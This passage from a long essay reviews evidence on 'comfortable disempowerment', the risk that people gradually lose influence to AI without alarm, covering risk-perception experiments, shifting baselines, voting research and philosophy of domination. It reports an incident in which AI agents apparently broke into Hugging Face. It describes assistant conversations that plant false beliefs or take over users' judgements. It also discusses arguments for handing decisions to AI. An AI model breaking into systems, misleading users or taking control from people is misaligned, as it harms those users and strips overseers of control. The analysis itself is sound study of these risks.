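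Respondents were much calmer about AI as a conversation partner in elderly care. It had the third-lowest risk rating of all the statements (−6) and the second most positive overall evaluation (+18), just ahead of AI as a helper with one's own tasks. Company and everyday help are also likely ways for people to become dependent on AI. Pollsters will therefore find alarm about AI surveillance and approval of AI assistance, although both could reduce people's influence.

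### Useful things seem safer

The more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they usually think it is. In the real world, risk and benefit may instead rise together, because societies tolerate dangerous technologies if they are useful enough and tend to ban dangerous ones that are useless. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains people's judgements by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which they infer both the risks and the benefits of a thing from their general feeling about it. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, will judge it both useful and safe.

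If this is a shortcut, people should use it more when they are in a hurry. In the first of two experiments, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and bicycles. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating. The correlation between an item's perceived risk and benefit averaged −0.12 among students who took their time and −0.37 among those in a hurry. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71. The sample was small, though, and when the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each student, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

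The second experiment bears more directly on comfort. Just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each. After reading about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned any benefits. But the texts moved the intended rating in only half of all trials, and the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of those.

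Efendic and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The table gives the average change in the rating that each text did not discuss.

| What the text said | Rating it did not discuss | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
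| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

The first row matters most for comfortable disempowerment. People who learned that a technology was useful thought it less risky, even though they had learned nothing about its safety. The second row shows that playing down a technology's benefits did not make people think it more dangerous, so a campaigner who argues that AI is overrated may not make anyone more worried about it.

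These experiments are better evidence for the effect than for its cause, because neither shows that feelings connect the two ratings. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. They also found a somewhat stronger link between the two ratings among participants in a pleasant mood. That would be important if it meant that comfortable people rely more on the shortcut, but the researchers measured mood without trying to change it. Earlier experiments had found that bad moods also strengthen the link.

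The same pattern appears in opinions about AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the German respondents with 119 academic AI experts. The correlation between the risk and the benefit that a person saw in AI was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, so the experts were more inclined to regard AI as both useful and dangerous. Perceived benefit counted about twice as much as perceived risk in the public's overall verdict on AI, and about three times as much in the experts'. A correlation can't show whether people fear AI less because they see its benefits or see fewer benefits because they fear it. Still, if benefits weigh this heavily, people whose lives AI clearly improves will probably judge it favorably even when they know of some risks.

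The affect heuristic may make people less alarmed than they would be if AI brought them no benefits, but it has not prevented alarm from growing. American liberals grew more worried about extinction between 2023 and 2026, even as AI became far more useful. Other things also changed over that period, including the amount of bad news about AI.

### Conversations that users approve of

People can also approve of a conversation that weakens their judgement. *Who's in Charge?*, whose four authors include Duvenaud and two Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The study counts a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it gives people false beliefs, leads them to make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or leads them to act against their values.

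The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for these effects. They looked for conversations such as those in which the assistant confirmed that relatives were spying on the user, called a partner "toxic", or wrote a complete love message and told the user how many hours to wait before sending it. An AI model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

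Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Milder cases were more common when the subject was personal. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three effects, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds, interactions with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average interaction. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, approval was well below average if users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that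 weren't theirs. But it was above average if they had come to believe something false.

Users probably don't disapprove until they notice a problem. Some people who had sent messages drafted by an AI assistant came back to say that the words weren't their own and that they regretted sending them. Most people who had acted on false beliefs still held those beliefs, so they saw nothing to regret.

Some of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers often recognised an action as contrary to a user's values because the user expressed regret, and people expressing regret seldom give a thumbs up. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less obliging answer. Some may like to defer to an adviser. Still, the ratings show that people generally don't find these exchanges unpleasant at the time, so a company that judged its assistant by user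 approval would get little warning of a problem.

Approval can also influence how companies train their assistants. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. It neither strongly favoured such answers nor reliably discouraged them.

This study concerns people's control over their own beliefs and choices, and someone whose assistant writes her love letters still has as much influence over her government as before. The study is relevant to gradual disempowerment because satisfaction was a poor guide to whether people were losing something. Users complained after a message had gone badly, but if a society hands over its decisions and gets good results, its members may never feel that regret.

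### Prosperity and political attention

Elections could also hide a loss of influence. Political scientists have long observed that governments tend to gain votes when the economy does well and lose them when it does badly. Voters who judge by results don't have to follow policy in detail. This works tolerably well as long as governments that stop listening to people also end up serving them badly, because voters then lose income and vote against the government. In comfortable disempowerment, incomes keep rising even if people can no longer change a policy they dislike, so a voter who judges by her income would see no reason to object.

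Voters who are uneasy about losing influence may still prefer the party that presided over growth, because a vote combines many judgements in one choice. Prosperous voters' support for that party therefore doesn't show that they don't care about influence. Experiments with invented candidates separate these motives better. Researchers randomly vary the candidates' policies and respect for democratic rules, then ask people whom they would vote for. Candidates who break the rules typically lose some support, but many voters stay with one whose party or policies they prefer. These voters trade democratic principles for other things they want, but those things are often partisan, so the experiments are weak evidence that people would accept the same trade for a higher income.

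Some people have long argued that prosperity has the opposite effect. People who no longer worry about food and rent have more attention to spare for public life, and may demand a greater say in it. That doesn't always happen. The Gulf monarchies have used oil revenue to provide generous public services for decades without giving their citizens much power.

This evidence comes from ordinary politics, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. A politician who bends the election rules takes something away from voters and gives them somebody to blame. Comfortable disempowerment can happen while elections continue as before and without anyone abolishing a right. If voters tolerate some open violations of democratic rules, they may react even less to a loss of influence that breaks no rule, but this is a guess.

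### Better services, less control

The most direct evidence about AI, and the best evidence that comfort doesn't make people indifferent, is an experiment by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), which they describe in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They asked 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to read about three kinds of government work: administering taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail. For each kind, participants read one of five versions, chosen at random. In the first, human officials did the work. In the second, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits and added a warning about one of the following:

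- **dependency**, meaning that the government loses its human expertise and can no longer manage without AI;
- **contestability**, meaning that people may be unable to challenge an AI system's decisions effectively;
- **assessability**, meaning that outsiders can't see how the system reaches its decisions.

After each text, participants answered questions about their trust in the government and their sense of losing control. One statement about control was that anonymous forces were making the decisions that affected their lives.

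| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and a dependency warning | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and a contestability warning | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and an assessability warning | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

The second row comes closest to how people would encounter comfortable disempowerment. Participants who read only about AI's benefits trusted the government more but felt that they had less control. They noticed the loss without anyone pointing it out, which is evidence against the idea that people overlook a loss of control whenever they gain from it. But people who trust their government more also have less reason to demand their control back, so they may notice the loss without acting on it politically. The experiment didn't measure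 whether participants wanted to do anything about it.

The rise in trust may be somewhat inflated. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read about AI's efficiency, so some may have been repeating what they had read.

Compared with the version about human officials, the warnings raised the sense of losing control by about 1.2 to 1.3 points, while the benefits alone raised it by 0.36. After reading about dependency, 82% of participants were above the midpoint of the scale. Depending on the warning, between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI. All of these participants had also read about the benefits, so knowing that AI improves public services did not stop most of them from objecting once they understood the risks.

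Wuttke and colleagues expect governments to experience "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win public support and AI spreads, but its downsides then become more apparent and trust declines. Their experiment supports the claim that people object when they know about the downsides. It can't show that people will find out about them, because the researchers supplied the warnings themselves, on a page that participants could not leave for 30 seconds. Dependency is particularly hard to see from outside, because a tax office that could no longer function without AI may be sending out refunds faster than before.

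No group read a warning without the benefits, so the study also can't show how much the benefits softened the warnings. Participants only read about better services. People who had enjoyed such services for ten years would have more to lose by giving them up, and might react less strongly to the same warning.

Economic experiments outside AI also suggest that people value control for its own sake, since participants often give up some money to make a decision themselves. In those experiments, however, the participant's choice determines the outcome. A single citizen has very little influence over her government, so she might not pay much to keep it, even if all citizens together would lose a great deal by giving up theirs.

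## Why slow change goes unnoticed and unanswered

Most descriptions of gradual disempowerment make it both slow and comfortable, so readers can easily mistake an effect of slowness for an effect of comfort. Either can occur without the other. A fishery that shrinks over 40 years slowly ruins the villages that depend on it, while an AI system that took over a country in a week but left every salary intact would be quick and, at least for a while, comfortable. Research on the weather suggests that slowness alone dulls people's attention, even to changes that make them miserable.

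### A moving idea of normal

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state of the sea and measured later losses from there. By the time their successors arrived, the stocks had shrunk again, and this lower level became the new standard. Each generation therefore recorded a moderate decline and missed the overall collapse. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome. A shifting baseline now means any tendency to judge change against the recent past, so that a long decline looks small at every point.

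Pauly's mechanism would be slow because it works through retirement. But Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that the same people can change their idea of normal within a few years. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about the weather and compared the temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some places had warmed or cooled much more than others since the 1980s, so the researchers could test whether people still remarked on unusual temperatures after several years of them. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

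People tweeted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than the 1980s average, or a hot and humid week was hotter, but they stopped as those temperatures recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the data, temperatures 3°C below that average no longer prompted extra tweets after about five years in a row. The response to unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern implies that people base their idea of normal weather on the weather two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most.

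People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, such as by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these tweets more negative, and still did after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on something that continued to make them less happy. This is the best available evidence on the effect of slowness by itself, because comfort can't explain why they stopped. People who lost influence to AI while living comfortably would not even have a worse mood to alert them.

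People often illustrate this with the frog that sits in slowly heating water until it boils, a story Moore and colleagues call apocryphal. Real frogs jump out when the water gets too warm. The story also doesn't quite fit the Twitter users, who evidently noticed the heat but stopped finding it worth mentioning.

Tweets are a weak sign of political concern, since someone can stop tweeting about mild winters and still vote for a carbon tax. In a preliminary comparison of counties, belief in climate change was related to how unusual temperatures were relative to the recent baseline, even after controlling for total warming since the 1980s. The researchers say this connection needs more study. They looked only at average temperatures, and suspect that storms, floods and wildfires are harder to get used to.

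In the model that Moore and colleagues fitted to their data, the temperature people expect is a weighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years ago. Suppose the climate warms steadily by 0.05°C a year and the temperatures in that average are four years old on average. Today's weather is then 0.2°C warmer than people expect (0.05 × 4). That gap doesn't grow as the warming continues. It is 0.2°C after ten years and still 0.2°C after 80, when the climate has warmed by 4°C. Ordinary variation between years easily hides a gap of that size. When the researchers applied their model to 40 simulations of a high-emissions century, an average of 26% of years felt cooler than expected.

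The same thing happens to any quantity that declines steadily. Suppose people's influence falls by 3% a year for 30 years, measured on a scale that nobody has built yet.

| Year | Influence | Loss since the start | Loss against five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 10 | 74 | 26% | 14% |
| 20 | 54 | 46% | 14% |
| 30 | 40 | 60% | 14% |

People end up losing about 60% of their influence, yet from the fifth year onwards a minister can truthfully say that the country has lost only 14% over the past five years, or since about the election before last. Measured in percentage points, the decline even seems to slow, from 14 points in the first five years to less than seven in the last five.

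Temperature records from the 1980s still exist, but there is no single measure of influence. Labour's share of income and ratings of democracy each capture part of it. A voter who wanted to know how much say people like her had 20 years ago would still mostly have to rely on memory, and her sense of what was normal may have shifted since then.

### The lake that stopped freezing

How large a trend looks also depends on the form in which people see it. Princeton, New Jersey, has had few dramatic climate disasters, but its residents used to skate on Lake Carnegie. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of their project, reports that residents felt a loss when the lake repeatedly failed to freeze. Their reaction led the researchers to ask whether people notice a trend more easily when each year's result is a yes or a no, such as whether the lake froze.

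Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested this with a fictional town. They showed more than 700 participants either a graph of the town's winter temperatures or a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The trends in the two sets of data were equally strong. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature graph did. They even thought the temperature had changed more. The results held with records from real lakes.

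Liu and colleagues estimate that showing people the lake record instead of temperatures raised perceived impact by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a decent effect for a change of graph. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the average person who saw the lake record perceived a larger impact than about 66% of those who saw temperatures.

In a further experiment with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a point where the pattern shifted, and agreed more closely on when it happened. The researchers call this shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual.

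Some parts of human influence can also be checked with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claimant can get an official to reconsider an AI system's decision, or whether a tax office could work for a month with its AI switched off. People would probably notice the loss of such abilities sooner than a fall in an index of influence, so anyone choosing warning signs could start with them. But when a campaigner relies on these signs, some of their effect comes from making a steady decline look sudden. The experiments also measured how much change people saw, and the researchers leave open whether seeing more would lead anyone to act.

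### Waiting for an event

Governments can attend to only a few problems at once, and statistics alone often fail to get a new one onto the list. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems need a push, such as a disaster, and called it a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later made the idea precise enough to measure. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) recount in *During Disaster*, he defined a potential focusing event as one that:

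- is sudden and relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals that harm could follow;
- concentrates that harm on a particular place or community;
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

The standard example is the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Sudden risks from AI can produce events of this kind, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Comfortable disempowerment meets no part of the definition, because it advances a little on most working days, hurts nobody in particular, and never becomes known to everyone at once.

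But an event does not guarantee a response. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States regularly draw attention but seldom change policy, partly because opponents fill the debate with their own account of the problem. Single events also tend to achieve less than a series of them. So the lack of a focusing event puts slow risks at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the *Exxon Valdez* spill suggests.

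*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and in many places, shows early signs, and gets uneven attention and too little action. AIDS had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration did not begin to treat it as a full-blown crisis until the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had long warned about organised crime, but politicians made it a priority only after the lawyer Derk Wiersum was murdered outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019.

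Slow change was not the only cause of either delay. AIDS at first struck gay men and drug users, whom many politicians were content to ignore. Both cases also caused discomfort and still met a delayed response, which is rather worrying for a comfortable risk like gradual disempowerment. Another of Boin and colleagues' examples, the accumulation of personal data by companies and governments, is much closer to that risk. They attribute it partly to people's demand for convenience, and its early signs are scattered episodes, such as leaks, that each look manageable.

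They also explain how a competent response can make matters worse. When officials deal effectively with a symptom, attention fades and the underlying threat keeps growing. With AI, a regulator might rightly fix an unfair benefits algorithm, and the public would then have less reason to ask why the ministry can no longer assess claims without an algorithm. The slow build-up gives governments time to act, but they have to recognize that they need to.

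Research on creeping crises overrepresents failures, because researchers find these crises by looking back from a disaster. Slow problems that governments handled get less study. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen by more than two thirds since the mid-1960s, and that fall followed decades of statistics, taxes and health warnings rather than one shocking event. Slowness therefore doesn't rule out a response. But smoking caused deaths that statisticians could count, and the response still took a very long time.

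### What voters reward

Elections could encourage politicians to act before a disaster if voters rewarded them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters rewarded early action in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined election results from nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties with data on federal spending on natural disasters, separating relief after a disaster from preparedness beforehand. They then compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings in the vote.

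Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 spent. The researchers detected no electoral gain from preparedness spending, yet they estimate that a dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, so the next dollar might prevent less. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to one.

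The paper's tests suggest that voters responded to who received the money, rather than failing to think ahead as its title implies. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but did not measurably reward relief that served everyone, such as grants for clearing debris. If voters had short memories, spending in the year before an election should have won much more support than spending over three years, but it won about the same. Presidents got no credit even for preparedness projects that began and ended within a single term.

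On this evidence, a politician who protected people's influence over their institutions would be in an especially weak position with voters. She would be protecting a collective good and preventing a loss that most voters had never experienced, while her opponent could offer every household cheaper services and a better AI assistant. The comfort these private benefits bring makes a slow, shared loss of influence even harder to address.

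Voters may still want prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69% put disaster prevention before relief when they had to choose, and 20% did the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted the government also chose prevention, and the preference held after respondents were given arguments for the other side. People said they would reward a governor for prevention. Answering a survey has no consequences for the respondent, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

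Both sets of findings can be right. Voters may favour prevention without learning which politicians paid for it, because television crews film a president handing out relief after a hurricane but rarely film a flood wall on a dry day. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. This is more hopeful than concluding that voters are short-sighted, because publicity could help. The pattern also resembles polls on AI, in which large majorities support safety rules when a pollster describes them but few people raise the subject themselves. The comparison is limited because people know what a flood wall protects them from, but nobody has seen a society that has permanently lost its influence to AI.

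### Telling people that it is near

If people are calm only because they think the danger is far off, an earlier date should alarm them. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Some participants read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026. Others read the same forecast with the date 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast.

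Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about job losses, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that read forecasts, they found that reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060, the most distant date, was the only one that significantly raised worry on its own. The researchers suspect that participants found it more believable.

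If they are right that readers doubted the forecasts, the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of distance in time than it seems. The forecasts hardly changed when people expected job losses to happen, and people's response to a warning they don't believe doesn't show how they would feel if they believed it. Menon and Zhang also ran the survey in March 2024, when a forecast of mass automation by 2026 sounded less plausible than it would have two years later. The safest conclusion is that announcing an early date does little by itself.

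By 2026, the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*). Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about what AI would do to jobs, but described it as an issue that had not strongly polarised politics. This doesn't prove apathy, since an issue can matter without dividing the parties. But many people already expect serious harm soon, without being persuaded to, and that expectation has not produced the kind of conflict that earlier technological upheavals did, so distance in time can't be the whole explanation.

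Disbelief may also explain some of the public's lack of urgency. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, respondents tended to regard transformative AI developments as unlikely. People who doubt that a change will happen at all have little reason to care whether it is forecast for five years from now or 40.

### If the change takes years instead of decades

Like climate change, the loss of influence to AI is gradual and comes from countless ordinary decisions, with no single culprit. Because of these similarities, the weather research gives good reason to expect that people would get used to losing influence.

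Climate change is an imperfect guide to the politics of AI. As Gilens and colleagues note, it is among the most polarised issues, and people who oppose climate policies don't necessarily oppose other kinds of prevention. AI has not yet divided voters in the same way.

The largest difference between AI and climate change may be speed. Moore and colleagues' argument depends on people's expectations adjusting faster than the climate changes. With AI, people could lose influence faster than their expectations adjust. The next table spreads the same 60% loss of influence over shorter periods, at a constant annual rate, and shows how large it looks to someone who compares the present with five years ago.

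| Time taken to lose 60% | Annual decline | Loss against five years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 3% | 14% |
| 15 years | 6% | 26% |
| 10 years | 9% | 37% |
| 6 years | 14% | 53% |

A person with a five-year baseline sees less than a quarter of a 30-year loss at any one time, but nearly all of a six-year loss by the end. People may judge institutions against a longer or shorter period than they judge the weather, but slower losses would still be harder to notice. In late 2026, a window from two to eight years ago runs from 2018 to 2024, so much of what people count as normal still predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. From 2031, the whole window will fall after that release.

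Fast change can also put a problem on the agenda without a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues note that when the figures for a problem rise quickly, they can draw attention to it much as a sudden disaster would. This happened with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. But health agencies were counting the sick. Unless someone measures influence, there will be no rising figures to draw attention to its loss, however fast people lose it. And a rapid decline that people notice in its fourth year may leave them less time to respond than a slow one they notice in its fifteenth.

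People's influence may change more slowly than AI's abilities. New models arrive every few months, while laws, careers and the way ministries work take much longer to change. People could therefore see that AI is transforming their work but miss the slower shift in who makes decisions, particularly if each new model is more useful to them than the last.

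## Judging how bad a comfortable loss of influence would be

Comfort and slow change would dull people's alarm whether or not the loss of influence was serious, so research on attention can't show that calm people are mistaken. They would be right to worry about other things if little of value disappeared along with their influence, which depends on what influence is good for.

### The case that comfort is enough

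Some moral theories hold that all that matters is how well people's lives go for them. Hedonism, the simplest of these, counts only pleasure and pain. A hedonist values the vote because governments that need votes tend to build hospitals. If AI built better hospitals without pressure from voters, she would have no reason to regret losing the vote. Most people would give up little direct control anyway, since one voter almost never decides an election.

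Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts as people would want, could be better in every respect. Once such systems exist, leaving big decisions to humans might look like leaving them to a ten-year-old. He also thinks a handover could increase people's effective control. A finance minister who wants to end a recession but doesn't know how has authority but little control over the recession. If AI could prevent wars or epidemics that human governments would fail to prevent, people would die if humans insisted on deciding everything themselves.

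*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't have to understand the authority's reasoning, because they can judge it by its record. But Raz applied this only where people can still assess the record independently, and Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability between the authority and the people following it threatens that condition. For example, few people could tell whether a 50-year economic plan served their interests, even though anyone can check a simpler result, such as whether a bridge stands.

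In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit argued that much depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may be left approving decisions over which they have no real power. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and adjust the AI's goals. He guesses that if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either a few people seizing most of it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

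Davidson makes a good case for giving decisions to AI that serves the whole population, once people have strong evidence that it does. His argument is less reassuring if competition pushes ministries and firms to hand decisions to whatever AI works best for them before anyone has that evidence.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people can be unfree even if nobody ever stops them from doing what they want. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says a person is dominated in a choice to the extent that another agent can interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it or credibly threatening to do any of these. If an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak, she speaks only with the employer's permission.

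In an interview with Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit explained that to the Romans, a slave was still a slave even if his master was so kind and gullible that the slave did almost anything he liked. American colonists objected to a similar position in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished.

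Interference can also occur without domination. *Digital Domination* gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro, which upsets the stranger's plans without doing her any injustice. Pettit is concerned with whether people are secure against others' power. They are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Someone can lack this security without realising it, so a comfortable population's calm would not show that it was free.

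The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this to benevolent AI that is far more intelligent than people. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." Citizens can live freely under a government because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow doubts that they could ever overthrow a superintelligence, however friendly. Rost reaches a similar conclusion by testing a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements for good government. The authority fails four, and Rost thinks better institutions could fix two of those failures. The other two, domination and reasoning that citizens can't follow, would require new political theory.

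Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Luck imagines a future humanity so corrupted by luxury that it decides to destroy other civilisations before they can threaten its comfort. An AI could prevent the slaughter only if it had the power to override humanity. The future in which it does so seems better, even though humanity then has a master. Parents also have power over their children that the children can't check, and few people think parents should give it up.

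Luck's examples show that other goods can outweigh freedom from domination, but losing that freedom may still be bad. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would use its power well.

Pettit's theory also fits some versions of gradual disempowerment better than others. Domination requires an agent, which can be a company or a state, and the agent has to know that it has the power to interfere. If control passes to markets and software that nobody directs, there may be no agent that dominates. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the main wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes Kolodny's account, only individual human beings can stand in this relation, so a few AI owners could subordinate everyone else but an AI system could not.

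AI might reduce some kinds of domination. Pettit thinks many American employers dominate their workers because they can fire them at will. If AI made a generous guaranteed income possible, a worker could ignore her boss's moods, though she would then depend on whoever paid the income.

### What contentment shows

People who have lost their influence may say they are happy because they have unconsciously stopped wanting it. The philosopher Jon Elster called this process adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished it from deliberately learning to want less, as a monk might. If people's wants have shrunk to fit their options, their satisfaction is weak evidence of how good those options are.

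The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Sen argued that the widows, who were among the most deprived people in Indian society, reported fewer problems because they had learned to expect little.

Similar reasoning applies to freedom. IEET's *Freedom*, a discussion of Pettit's ideas, describes a prisoner who comes to want only what the warden allows. His wishes are no longer frustrated, but he is still in prison. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) notes that defenders of slavery cited happy slaves as a reason not to free them. It also argues that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. That claim is much stronger and harder to accept, because people give up some autonomy for money whenever they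 take a job.

AI could make preferences adapt faster. Kulveit argues that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what its consumers want. People who spend their evenings with AI-made films and AI companions might come to see taking part in politics as unusual and optional.

Sen, however, had other evidence that the widows were badly off. In comfortable disempowerment, people would be healthy, long-lived and well housed, so most evidence of that kind would suggest they were doing well. If their preferences have adapted, their contentment is weak evidence that nothing is missing, but the adaptation doesn't show that they lack anything. To conclude that they do, one has to believe, as Sen does, that a say in collective decisions is itself part of a good life. Distrusting contentment also has dangers. People who have adapted to a disability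 and live happily could rightly object if an outsider dismissed their happiness as a mistake.

Alexis de Tocqueville worried that comfort could weaken people's abilities. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a vast, mild government that provides for its citizens' needs and pleasures and spares them the trouble of thinking. It resembles a parent, but it keeps its citizens in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. They still vote, but they return to dependence once they have picked a master. Tocqueville doubted that people who had given up running their own affairs would choose good leaders.

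If he is right, a comfortable population would gradually lose the skills it needed to take control back. The evidence since 1840 is mixed. Welfare states have grown enormously, and their citizens still strike, protest and vote governments out. But those states needed their citizens' work and taxes throughout.

### Would people choose the machine?

Nozick (1974) made the best-known argument that more matters to people than how their lives feel. In *The Experience Machine*, he imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like. They float in a tank and believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and concluded that people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have pleasant experiences.

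Later researchers tested whether this reaction depends on the starting point. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked small groups of students to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's version and several others. In one, participants advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and enjoyed that half far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the test with a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

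| Situation | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| You could leave real life for a machine | 16% |
| You are in a machine, and your real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| You are in a machine, and your real life is as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris has lived half in each, and the machine is far more enjoyable | 55% |
| Boris has lived half in each, and both are equally enjoyable | 10% |

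Neutralising the starting point accounted for only about 12 of the roughly 40 percentage points between the first and fourth rows, though philosophers often attribute the difference to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Asking about a stranger accounted for another 12 points, and removing distracting details for 16. De Brigard (2025) adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

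The last two rows suggest that many people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality for enough pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* dismisses Rowland's result because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. That was a flaw, but participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference.

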